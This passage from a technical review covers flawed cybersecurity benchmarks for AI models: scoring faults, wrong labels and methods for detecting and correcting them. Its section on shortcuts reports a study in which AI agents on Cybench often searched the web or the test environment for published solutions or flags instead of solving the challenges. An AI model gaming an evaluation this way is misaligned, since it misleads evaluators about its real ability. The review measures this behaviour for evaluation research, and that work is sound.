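A CVE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports a 90% success rate on 34 of the 40 tasks, using version 1.0, which predates the corrections. The 90% may still be accurate, because the model may have carried out real attacks in nearly every run, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

### Flags obtained by shortcuts

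The faults in CVE-Bench were in the check. A flag check can work perfectly and still produce false passes.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how often this happens. The team, from the security company Dreadnode, gave 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges to 22 models from seven developers. The agents could run commands and search the web, and had up to 30 minutes per challenge. Each model tried every challenge once under each of three conditions:

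- **No instruction:** the agent received no rule about shortcuts.
- **Standard instruction:** the agent had to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or looking for the flag in the test environment.
- **Severe instruction:** the agent received a list of prohibited shortcuts and a warning that using any of them meant automatic failure.

This produced 1,518 runs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the record of every run. A simple program then searched them for suspicious patterns, because Sonnet tended to miss signs of a shortcut in records with more than 100 messages. Sonnet reviewed the cases where the two disagreed again, and a human reviewer settled those still unresolved. The analysis excludes Grok 4.20's 23 runs under the standard instruction because the model ended most of them almost immediately, which leaves 1,495 runs.

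The researchers counted a run as cheating if the agent searched the web or the test environment for a published solution or for the flag itself. They allowed searches for general techniques. They call a pass with no sign of cheating a "solve" and report the solve rate separately from the pass rate.

Without an instruction, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, for a mean pass rate of 41.5%. But 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved a shortcut. The remaining 132 give a mean solve rate of 26.1%. Every model tried a shortcut at least once except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no challenges in this condition.

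### Do the shortcuts hide a lack of ability?

The difference between 41.5% and 26.1% is a fair measure of how many passes lack proof of a genuine solution. The score probably overstates the models' ability by less than that, because a run counts as cheating if the agent searched for a solution, even if the search found nothing useful. Without a rule against searching, a model may also look up an answer that it could have worked out.

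The runs with instructions test this directly. The table gives the number of challenges passed, out of 23 per model.

| Model | Passes, no instruction | Solves, no instruction | Solves, standard instruction | Solves, severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
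| All models except Grok 4.20 | 205 | 130 | 174 | 173 |

Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated by a factor of five, because only two of its ten passes were clean. But when told to work legitimately, it solved nine challenges without a detected shortcut. Claude Opus 4.8 used shortcuts in 11 of its 19 passes, then solved 20 challenges without any when given the same instruction. For these models, the raw pass rate was a better guide to ability than the rate of clean passes in the same runs.

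The same is true of the 21 models with usable runs as a group. The standard instruction barely changed their passes, from 205 to 204, but raised their solves from 130 to 174. The raw pass rate without an instruction was 42.4%, and the solve rate with the standard instruction was 36.0%. This suggests an overstatement of about six points, compared with the 15 that the headline figures imply.

That estimate depends on the audit having caught most of the shortcuts in the instructed runs. Each model also had only one attempt per challenge, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance. The fall from 20 to 14 for Opus 4.8 is somewhat larger than that, so the severe wording may have discouraged legitimate work as well. The result also won't hold for every benchmark. CTFusion, another study of capture-the-flag tasks, found that a no-cheating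 instruction reduced the pass rate by 29%, so the shortcuts in that study apparently produced many flags that the agents couldn't have obtained otherwise.

Instructions also leave some false passes in place. Their number fell from 78 to 30 under the standard instruction and to 11 under the severe one, where eight models still had at least one. Web searches became much rarer, while attempts to find the answer in the test environment rose slightly, from 15 runs to 20. Kouremetis (2026), in a shorter version of *Every Model Cheats*, writes that the instructions increased cheating by four models. The full paper attributes these small increases to chance, which is the better reading because each model had only one attempt per challenge. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that instructions are an easy first measure, but that only changes to the environment, such as cutting off internet access,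 can prevent the remaining false passes.

Even an agent without internet access may have been trained on the answer. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 usable write-ups of competition challenges from a public website after excluding the competitions in their test benchmarks. A developer that trains on large parts of the web may not exclude write-ups of benchmark challenges. If a model reproduces a solution from such a write-up, its transcript contains no search or suspicious command, and an audit like Dreadnode's will count the pass as a legitimate solve.

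One way to look for memorised answers is to ask the questions without giving the model any tools. *Beyond Success Rate* did this with BOTS v1, a public set of questions about a simulated security incident that an agent should answer by searching log files. Some models answered a substantial share of the questions correctly without seeing the logs. The experiment used defensive questions, so it doesn't measure memorisation in Cybench, but both sets of tasks have been public for years.

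### Why earlier audits found so few

Two earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. In late 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported it in about 0.3% of logs. In April 2026, the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Kouremetis and colleagues cite both audits and say the actual problem is an order of magnitude worse.

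The percentages don't all measure the same thing:

| Audit | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Searches for flags and published solutions | All logs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Looked-up solutions and overwritten tests | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, no instruction | Passes with any sign of a shortcut | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, no instruction | Passes with any sign of a shortcut | All 506 runs | 15.4% |
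| Dreadnode, no instruction | Any sign of a shortcut, even in a failed run | All 506 runs | 33.0% |
| Dreadnode, severe instruction | Passes with any sign of a shortcut | 185 passes | 5.9% |

NIST's 0.3% is a share of all logs, so its counterpart in the Dreadnode study is 15.4% or 33.0%, depending on whether failed attempts count. The Meerkat figure has the same denominator as the 37.1%, since both are shares of successful runs. But Meerkat counted runs that an agent solved by finding a public write-up or overwriting a test, while Dreadnode counted any search that named the challenge or the competition, as well as attempts to find the flag in the test environment.

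The setup probably matters at least as much as the definition. Dreadnode gave its agents web search tools and, in the first condition, no rule against using them to find answers. Kouremetis and colleagues note that other evaluations may already include instructions that suppress cheating. In their own severe condition, such instructions cut the share of unearned passes from 37.1% to 5.9% with the same challenges, tools and definition. That is not far from Meerkat's 3.4%, and the choice of models may account for part of the remaining difference.

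Cybench therefore has no single cheating rate that all three audits were measuring. To know how many of a model's flags were earned without cheating, an evaluator has to examine that model's runs. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, none of the four developers in their study that publish cybersecurity evaluations report doing this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench and calls the benchmark saturated.

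### Three ways to score a shortcut

An evaluator who finds shortcuts still has to decide what to do with those runs. The 506 Dreadnode runs without an instruction give three different results:

| Treatment of runs with a shortcut | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the flag | 210 / 506 | 41.5% |
| Count the run as a failure | 132 / 506 | 26.1% |
| Leave the run out | 132 / 339 | 38.9% |

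Accepting a flag obtained through a shortcut assumes that the agent could have solved the challenge anyway, and counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't. Excluding the run assumes that the remaining runs are just as difficult. If agents mainly take shortcuts when they are stuck, excluding those runs removes the hardest ones and makes the score too high.

In this example, the choice of scoring rule changes the pass rate by at most 15 points. It can have a far larger effect on a time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to measure ability on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule, but did not regard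 these figures as robust.

Time horizons are so sensitive to scoring because success rates can decline slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks, and its success rate drops by five percentage points each time the length doubles. If a more generous scoring rule adds 20 points at every length, the model's 50% time horizon rises by four doublings, from eight hours to 128, although its answers are the same.

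## Finding the wrong labels

Few evaluators can afford to have experts recheck every item, so most methods for finding wrong labels produce a list of suspect items for someone to examine. The methods use different criteria to flag items, and each misses some kinds of error.

The simplest methods look for contradictions in the data and require no knowledge of security. *VulValidate* compared the functions in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, ignoring comments and spacing. Of 25,807 distinct functions labeled "vulnerable", 2,707 (10.5%) also appeared with the label "not vulnerable". Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so checking each dataset separately would have missed them. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Cheng, Yang et al., 2025) reports nine Big-Vul functions labeled "vulnerable" whose code the supposed fix had not changed. These checks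 can't catch a wrong label that nothing else in the data contradicts. To find those errors, an auditor needs an independent estimate of the correct label.

### Confident learning

The best-known way to get such an estimate comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), in *Confident Learning*. Their method needs only the stored labels and a classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train the classifier on four of them and let it predict the fifth, then repeat until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
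2. Set a cut-off for each class: the average probability that the classifier gives this class on items that carry its label.
3. Find each item's likely class, which is the one whose probability reaches its cut-off. If several do, take the most probable. If none does, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items in a table of stored labels against likely classes. Items where the two differ are the suspects, and those whose stored label has the lowest probability go to the top of the list.

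In symbols, if X_j is the set of items labeled j and p_j(x) is the predicted probability of class j for item x, the cut-off is

t_j = (1 / |X_j|) × Σ p_j(x), summed over the items in X_j

Separate cut-offs help when vulnerable code is rare. A classifier trained mostly on safe functions may give an obviously flawed function only a 0.3 probability of being vulnerable. If functions labeled "vulnerable" average 0.2, the method still treats 0.3 as a sign of a vulnerability.

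The table shows nine functions, most of them from the earlier examples, with invented probabilities from two classifiers. Four of the stored labels are wrong.

| Function | Stored label | Ground truth | P(vulnerable), good classifier | P(vulnerable), classifier that learned the labeling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_name` | vulnerable | vulnerable | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| `copy_name` | vulnerable | vulnerable | 0.80 | 0.10 |
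| `read_address` | vulnerable | not vulnerable | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| `open_log` | vulnerable | not vulnerable | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| `print_help` | vulnerable | not vulnerable | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| `read_title` | not vulnerable | vulnerable | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| `close_log` | not vulnerable | not vulnerable | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| `get_version` | not vulnerable | not vulnerable | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| `is_zero` | not vulnerable | not vulnerable | 0.05 | 0.05 |

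With the good classifier, the cut-off for "vulnerable" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.62. The cut-off for "not vulnerable" is (0.15 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.70. The counts are:

| | Likely vulnerable | Likely not vulnerable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored label "vulnerable" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored label "not vulnerable" | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The method flags `read_title` and `print_help`, in that order, and both labels are wrong. It misses the wrong labels on `read_address`, which the classifier scores as risky, and `open_log`, which reaches neither cut-off. It also underestimates the noise. Scaling each row of the table up to its full number of items gives an estimate of 2.25 wrong labels out of nine, when there are four.

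The other classifier has learned the labeling rule's mistake, for example by treating old-fashioned code as vulnerable because developers often tidy it up during a fix. Held-out predictions don't expose this, because the same rule produced the held-out labels. The cut-offs are now 0.68 and 0.875, and the only suspect is `copy_name`, which is labeled correctly. Automatic correction would add a fifth error and leave the other four in place.

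Northcutt and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, which rules out this situation. Labels mined from commits violate that assumption, and detectors trained on Big-Vul behave rather like the second classifier. When *VulValidate* scored the detector LineVul against corrected labels, LineVul's precision fell from 91% to 47%. Removing the relabeled functions from the test set raised it to 76%, so about 72% of LineVul's false alarms on the corrected test set were functions whose "vulnerable" label the audit had overturned. Confident learning with LineVul's predictions would probably have failed to flag many of those wrong labels.

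A closely related score is supposed to protect training from bad labels. Cheng and colleagues give each item a difficulty d, based on the gap between its two class probabilities:

d = (1 − gap) / 2 if the prediction matches the stored label, and (1 + gap) / 2 if it doesn't

With two classes, this equals one minus the probability of the stored label, so it ranks items in the same order as step 4. Training starts with the easy items and adds harder ones later. The resulting detector reached an F1 of 0.89 on Big-Vul. Like CodeT5's 0.88, this is well above the roughly 0.72 that a perfect detector could reach on these labels, so it doesn't show that the method kept the errors out.

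*When Less is Enough* (2023) describes a detector that treats code without a "vulnerable" label as unlabeled rather than safe. Two developers checked apparently 200 items on which the detector disagreed with the stored label, and found 23 wrong labels. All 23 were on functions that were empty or had never been implemented, which a simple script could probably have found.

### When several models reject the answer key

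If many models independently choose the same answer to a question and the answer key gives a different one, the key may be wrong.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used ten models to look for wrong labels in eight security benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer gave the same answer and it differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions with a web search limited to authoritative sources, such as the CVE and CWE catalogues and vendors' security advisories.

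| Verdict | Questions | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Key correct, so the flag was a false alarm | 653 | 65.4% |
| Key wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Key and models' answer both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Some errors are obvious. One question asks for the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer key lists 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52.

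Other cases are less clear. For CVE-2021-42141, models had to rate a flaw's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The answer key copies the National Vulnerability Database's rating, which is high for all three. The same database record also contains an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that limits the effect to availability. The models' answers matched CISA's assessment, and the verifier agreed with it because the description mentions only denial of service. That judgment is reasonable, but the key matches one of two official ratings, so it is hardly a simple mistake.

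GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags, so the check was not fully independent. But it rejected the models' majority answer in about two thirds of cases, which suggests it wasn't just repeating its own answer. Two people reviewed 50 of its verdicts and confirmed 46. Of the remaining four, two were mistakes, and the cited evidence was not enough to decide the other two.

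### Why 23.8% is not an error rate

Of the flagged questions that were checked, 23.8% had a wrong key. The flagged questions are the ones most likely to have a wrong key, rather than a random sample, so this figure is not the benchmarks' overall error rate.

Adding the 16 cases where both answers were wrong gives 254 wrong keys, or 0.5% of all 48,662 questions. If the verdicts are right, that is a minimum, because nobody checked the 47,522 questions without a flag. The audit is consistent with an overall rate of about 1.5%, if 1% of the unchecked keys are wrong, or about 5.4%, if 5% are.

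A wrong key can go unflagged if the models have learned the same mistake as the person who wrote it, perhaps from the same web page. It can also go unflagged if the models' answers differ from the key but are split among several alternatives, or if fewer than half of the models give an answer different from the key.

The number of flags also doesn't reliably show which benchmark has the worst answer key. AthenaBench and SecEval account for 1,011 of the 1,140 flags, while RedSage-Bench, with 30,000 questions, has only 53. But more than 95% of AthenaBench is analytical tasks, such as rating a flaw's severity, on which several models can easily make the same mistake, while RedSage-Bench is almost entirely factual recall.

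### Wrong keys and broken scoring

Most of the faults that Berriche and colleagues found have nothing to do with the answer keys. They lie in the pipeline, meaning the prompts, settings and scripts that turn a model's output into a score. Three examples show how large the effects can be:

- **SecEval** limited answers to five tokens, the word fragments that models produce. GPT-5.4's provider required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With a valid limit it scored 81.4%.
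- **RedSage-Bench** cut off answers at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the script never saw an answer. Its score rose from 0% to 85.9% once it could finish.
- **CTI-Bench** left unreadable answers out of the count on one task. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

Pipeline faults can change a ranking much more than a wrong key, which affects only one question and does so for every model, because they affect many questions at once, often for only some of the models. An auditor corrects a key by consulting a source, but has to rescore stored answers or run the model again to fix a pipeline fault.

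Pipeline faults can also make the filter flag correct keys. SecEval has 927 questions with more than one correct option, and models often gave only one, as Gemma-4 did on a third of them. If the correct key is "A and D" and most models answer "D", the filter flags the question. Some of SecEval's 216 flags may have this cause, so auditors should repair the pipeline before they look for wrong keys.

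### Asking a language model to rate each change

A language model can check mined vulnerability labels by reading the commits they came from. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started with 43,029 changed functions from commits that a keyword search had identified as security fixes. As usual with keyword searches, some of the commits had nothing to do with security, such as one to a computer game whose message mentioned an "attack" on peaceful towns.

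A simple rule first removed test code, identified by file and function names. The model then received the old and new versions of each remaining function, the commit message and the other functions in the same commit. It rated the change from 0 (unrelated to fixing a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly a fix), and users of the data can choose a cut-off. The researchers also judged a random sample of 487 changes by hand. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

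| Changes kept | Functions | Share that are real fixes | Real fixes kept (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43,029 | 28.7% | 12,300 |
| Score of 1 or more | 26,518 | 43.1% | 11,400 |
| Score of 3 or more | 8,198 | 90.6% | 7,400 |
| Score of 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | 6,200 |

The table omits the cut-off of 2 because the published figures for it conflict.

A cut-off of 3 raises the share of correct labels from 28.7% to 90.6%, but it also discards about 40% of the real fixes, presumably the ones that are hardest to recognise. A detector may therefore score better both because the labels are cleaner and because the dataset is probably easier. The 90.6% is also less certain than the sample of 487 suggests, since only about 90 of those changes would have scored 3 or more.

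On a separate set of 775 changes, using the five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no answer raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.75 to 0.82. Leaving out the other functions in the commit lowered it to 0.78, while leaving out the commit message made almost no difference. The other four models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.71 and 0.76.

A high score from the model means that a change resembles a security fix, but it doesn't prove that the old code had a flaw.

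### Testing the label by running the code

The agents in *VulValidate* tried to provide that proof. In one case, a commit to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable. Three of the changes only added debugging messages. An agent built the old version and made the fourth function write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. The other three ran without a fault, so the agent rejected their labels.

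Failing to trigger a flaw is weak evidence that none exists. To reject a label, the agents also had to show that the disputed lines had run, show that their tools could have detected the suspected flaw, and explain from the source code why the label was wrong. They left 22% of the 35,849 labels undecided, mostly because they lacked conclusive evidence.

The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function, or about 12,000 hours in total. It cost $60,000, or roughly $1.70 per label. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 581 decisions without knowing what the agents had concluded. Depending on the dataset, they agreed with 90% to 92% of the agents' decisions to confirm a label and 93% to 99% of the decisions to reject one.

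### How far experts agree

Expert judgment is the usual standard for all these methods, but experts often disagree. Raw agreement can hide this, because two people who call nearly everything "correct" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) rechecked 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in 39 from Big-Vul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Its Big-Vul sample included all 70 functions that Croft and colleagues had judged. *VulValidate* used this overlap to compare the two teams with each other and with its agents. The last row compares the two people who reviewed the answer-key verdicts, with chance agreement calculated from their published kappa.

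| Comparison | Items | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two human audits, Big-Vul | 70 | 77% | 49% | 0.55 |
| Agents and *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Big-Vul | 92 | 77% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Agents and *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, DiverseVul | 87 | 78% | 56% | 0.50 |
| Agents and Croft and colleagues, Big-Vul | 63 | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Two reviewers of answer-key verdicts | 50 | 94% | about 81% | 0.68 |

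The two human teams disagreed on 16 of 70 functions, so we can hardly expect an automatic method to match both. The agents agreed with one team about as well as the teams agreed with each other.

Many of the disagreements concern what should count as vulnerable. Of the 21 Big-Vul functions on which the agents and *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* differed, the agents confirmed 17 as vulnerable. The human reviewers rejected seven of these because they located the reported flaw in another function, and ten because they didn't consider the commit a security fix. The agents accepted any real defect in the labeled function, whether or not it was the one in the CVE Record, and adding reviewers wouldn't resolve this difference in criteria.

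### How many items to check

Expert time is the main cost of a manual audit, so auditors usually check a sample. If they want to estimate an error rate p to within a margin E, the number of randomly chosen items they need is about

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.645 for 90%. If nothing is known about p, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. A margin of 5 points at 95% confidence then takes 385 items, and one of 10 points at 90% takes 68, close to the 70 per dataset that Croft and colleagues used. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. For large datasets the total size hardly matters.

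Stratified sampling divides the items into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The overall error rate is the weighted average

p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

where N_h is the size of group h, N is the total and p_h is the error rate found in the group's sample. For a fixed number of checks, the estimate is most precise if each group's share is proportional to N_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h)). Large groups therefore deserve more checks, and so do groups whose error rate is near one half.

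The question benchmarks can be split into flagged and unflagged questions. Suppose that 25% of the keys are wrong in the flagged group and 1% in the unflagged group, and that experts have time for 300 checks. To estimate the overall error rate, the rule assigns about 28 checks to the 1,140 flagged questions and 272 to the 47,522 unflagged ones. An auditor who wants to repair as many keys as possible should instead concentrate on the flagged questions, where each check is 25 times as likely to find a wrong key.

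A sample may contain no errors at all, which doesn't mean the group has none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one where this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, so called because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In the CyberGym audit, a language model found no inconsistency in 1,134 tasks after two rounds. Ding and Wu sampled 40 of these tasks and found no errors. The rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/40, or 7.5% (the exact equation gives 7.2%), so as many as 85 of the 1,134 tasks could still have an inconsistency that the model missed both times. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clean results, and 0.1% would take 3,000. These limits all assume that the reviewers make no mistakes.

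### Auditing only the items that models fail

When reviewers have little time, they often start with the tasks that good models keep failing, because the tasks themselves may be broken. The best-known example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a general programming benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must repair a real software project so that it passes stored tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

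That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, which is a serious defect. As with the flagged questions, the 59.4% applies only to the tasks selected for review. Reviewing failures is a good way to find false fails, but the audit could not find false passes among the 362 tasks that models usually passed, because it didn't review them. OpenAI found separately that models had seen some of the problems in training, which may have led to unearned passes.

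SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, now also has a checked version, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which Ding and Wu cite among the work that examines flawed task statements and evaluation conditions. If such a check selects tasks because models fail them, it will also miss errors in the tasks that models pass.

Correcting only the false fails can make a score less accurate. Take the earlier example of a model that passes 70 of 100 tasks, with five false passes and four false fails, and has actually solved 69. Auditing the 30 failures and correcting the four false fails raises the score to 74%, which is five points too high, while the original score was only one point too high. Removing the four faulty tasks instead doesn't help much. The score becomes 70 out of 96, or 73%, but the model solved only 65 of those 96, or 68%.

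The effect would have been larger on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 failed 221 tasks and had triggered the right defect in at most 20 of them, so auditing only the failures would have raised its score from 85.3% to at most 86.7%. Checking the passes lowered the score to 78.8%.

The remedy is to check a sample of the passes as well. In the example with 100 tasks, a random 30 of the 70 passes would contain about two false ones, which implies roughly five among all 70. Subtracting those five and adding the four false fails brings the estimate back to about 69, though with a sample this small the estimate could easily be off by several points.

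## Correcting for labels that stay wrong

Even a careful audit leaves some wrong labels behind, because experts only have time to check some of the items. A developer building a vulnerability detector therefore needs a training method that tolerates wrong labels, while an evaluator measuring a model's ability has to estimate the model's true score from a faulty test.

Successful training does not establish a detector's true score if the test set still contains labeling errors, because even a perfect detector can score badly against faulty labels.

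### Loss correction with a noise matrix

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The usual loss for one item is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the stored label. If it gives `read_name` a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable, the loss is 0.105 when the label is "vulnerable" and 2.303 when it is "not vulnerable". If `read_name` is in fact vulnerable, the wrong label therefore gives the classifier a much higher loss for a correct prediction.

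Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, adjust this penalty with a noise matrix T. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an item of true class i has the stored label j. With the class-conditional rates used earlier for `read_name` and `is_zero`, the matrix is:

| True class | Stored as "vulnerable" | Stored as "not vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
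| Vulnerable | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Not vulnerable | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Their forward correction converts the classifier's prediction about the true class into a prediction about the stored label, and then compares that with the label:

forward loss for stored label j = −ln(Σ T_ij × p_i), summed over the true classes i

For `read_name`, the predicted chance of the stored label "vulnerable" is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.722, which leaves 0.278 for "not vulnerable". The backward correction instead multiplies the ordinary losses by the inverse of the matrix:

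backward losses = T⁻¹ × ordinary losses

| Stored label of `read_name` | Ordinary loss | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 0.105 | 0.326 | −0.458 |
| Not vulnerable | 2.303 | 1.280 | 2.359 |

The forward correction nearly halves the penalty for contradicting a "not vulnerable" label, since one in five vulnerable functions is mislabeled that way. The backward losses average out correctly, though they look odd individually. For a vulnerable function, the expected loss is 0.80 × (−0.458) + 0.20 × 2.359 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

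Patrini and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the backward correction. For the forward correction, they prove the weaker result that, with ideal data, the classifier with the lowest corrected loss is also the best on clean labels. The forward correction still did better in their experiments, partly because it avoids inverting the matrix.

Both corrections require T, which developers rarely know. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier on the noisy labels and checking its output for an item that certainly belongs to one class. If `read_name` is certainly vulnerable and the classifier gives it a 0.8 probability of being labeled vulnerable, then presumably 20% of vulnerable functions are mislabeled. The method needs such an item for each class and a classifier that predicts the noisy labels accurately. In the experiments, estimating T was the main limit on how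 well the corrections worked.

A larger problem for vulnerability data is that a single matrix describes only class-conditional noise, where the error rate depends only on whether a function is vulnerable. Suppose that half of all vulnerable functions resemble `read_name` and are mislabeled 5% of the time, while the other half resemble `copy_name` and are mislabeled 40% of the time. The average is 22.5%. A classifier trained on these labels would give functions like `copy_name` a 0.60 probability of being vulnerable. If 2% of safe functions are also mislabeled, correcting with the average rate raises that probability to (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.775 − 0.02) = 0.77, which is closer to the correct value of 1 but still too low. A rare kind of flaw that is mislabeled 90% of the time would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the detector would still classify it as safe.

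### Co-teaching

Some methods skip the matrix and leave suspicious items out of training. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, rely on the observation that neural networks learn common patterns first and memorise odd labels later. Early in training, an item with a large loss is therefore more likely to have a wrong label. Two networks with different starting values train side by side on small batches of items:

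1. Each network selects the items in the batch on which its own loss is smallest.
2. The networks exchange their selections.
3. Each network trains only on the items it received.

The share of items they keep in training pass t is

R(t) = 1 − τ × min(t / 10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate. At 20% noise, the networks use 98% of the items in the first pass and 80% from the tenth pass on. The exchange matters because a network that trains on its own selection keeps reinforcing its own mistakes, whereas a second network may have made different ones.

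Han and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits after deliberately corrupting the labels. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Corrupted labels | Ordinary training | Forward loss correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other digits | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| 50%, spread over all other digits | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| 45%, each digit confused with one other | 57% | 0.2% | 88% |

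Loss correction worked best under mild noise but failed when the errors were frequent and followed a pattern, presumably because the estimated matrix was badly wrong. Co-teaching worked much better under those conditions.

These results depend on two things that vulnerability researchers usually lack. Han and colleagues gave the method the true noise rate, and they measured accuracy on clean test labels. (No model could score 91% on a test if half of its labels were wrong.)

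Label noise is also harder to correct when vulnerabilities are rare. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, decided against keeping only the items with small losses, because a model fits the larger class first and so has its largest losses on the smaller one. In their Firefox data, only about 20 of 9,600 files per release (0.2%) had a reported vulnerability. A method that drops the 20% of files with the largest losses could discard every file with a reported vulnerability.

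### Two-stage cleaning on Firefox

Croft and colleagues collected 22 Firefox releases from about three years and linked 443 publicly reported vulnerabilities to the files that contained them. They then looked for flaws these reports had missed. From fixes in later releases, they found 1,341 latent flaws, which were already in the code but not yet known. They also searched the bug tracker and found 474 that developers had fixed without announcing them as security problems. The reports therefore covered only 443 of the 2,258 flaws they identified, or about one in five. The labeling took two people about 100 hours.

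The hidden flaws were not a random selection. Use-after-free memory errors stayed hidden for 246 days on average, compared with 33 days for errors in checking where data came from. Hidden flaws were also relatively common in code that handles media and communication between processes.

Two-stage cleaning starts from the assumption that the "vulnerable" labels are right and the others are uncertain. Each file becomes a list of numbers that represents its code, so that similar files have similar lists. The method then works as follows:

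1. Average the lists of the vulnerable files, and separately those of all the other files. An unlabeled file that is closer to the second average counts as reliably safe.
2. Train a classifier to separate the vulnerable files from the reliably safe ones, and use it to label the files that remain.

The final detector trains on the cleaned labels. A one-stage version drops the uncertain files. Croft and colleagues trained each detector on one release, tuned it on the next and tested it on the one after that.

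| Treatment of the training labels | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 57.8% | 2.7% |
| Confident learning, suspects removed | 0.717 | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| One-stage cleaning | 0.734 | 59.4% | 3.2% |
| Two-stage cleaning | 0.773 | 66.5% | 3.0% |
| Known hidden flaws labeled "vulnerable" | 0.886 | 73.0% | 10.0% |

Two-stage cleaning clearly helped. The paper's headline 23.4% gain in recall, from 53.4% to 65.9%, applies only to reported flaws. On all known flaws, the gain was 15.1%. The researchers had also searched the test releases for hidden flaws, so the 15.1% gain is better evidence than a higher score on the original labels would be.

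The method was much worse at finding the wrong labels. Its first stage caught 55.5% of the known hidden flaws in the training releases, but only 2.9% of the files it flagged had one. At those rates, an auditor would have to read about 1,600 files per release to find 46 hidden flaws. Some of the other flagged files may contain flaws nobody has found yet, so the true precision could be higher. Confident learning, which compares stored labels with held-out predictions, caught only 11.3% of the known hidden flaws and lowered the detector's recall. Croft and colleagues suggest that the two classes overlap too much for it to work well.

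No method came close to the results in the last row of the table, although those results probably overstate the value of clean labels. Firefox had a new release about every seven weeks, and buffer overflows, the most common type of flaw, stayed latent for 209 days on average. Many latent flaws must therefore have been in both the training release and the test release. A detector trained with those flaws labeled could score well by recognising the same files.

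### Training on a tool's labels

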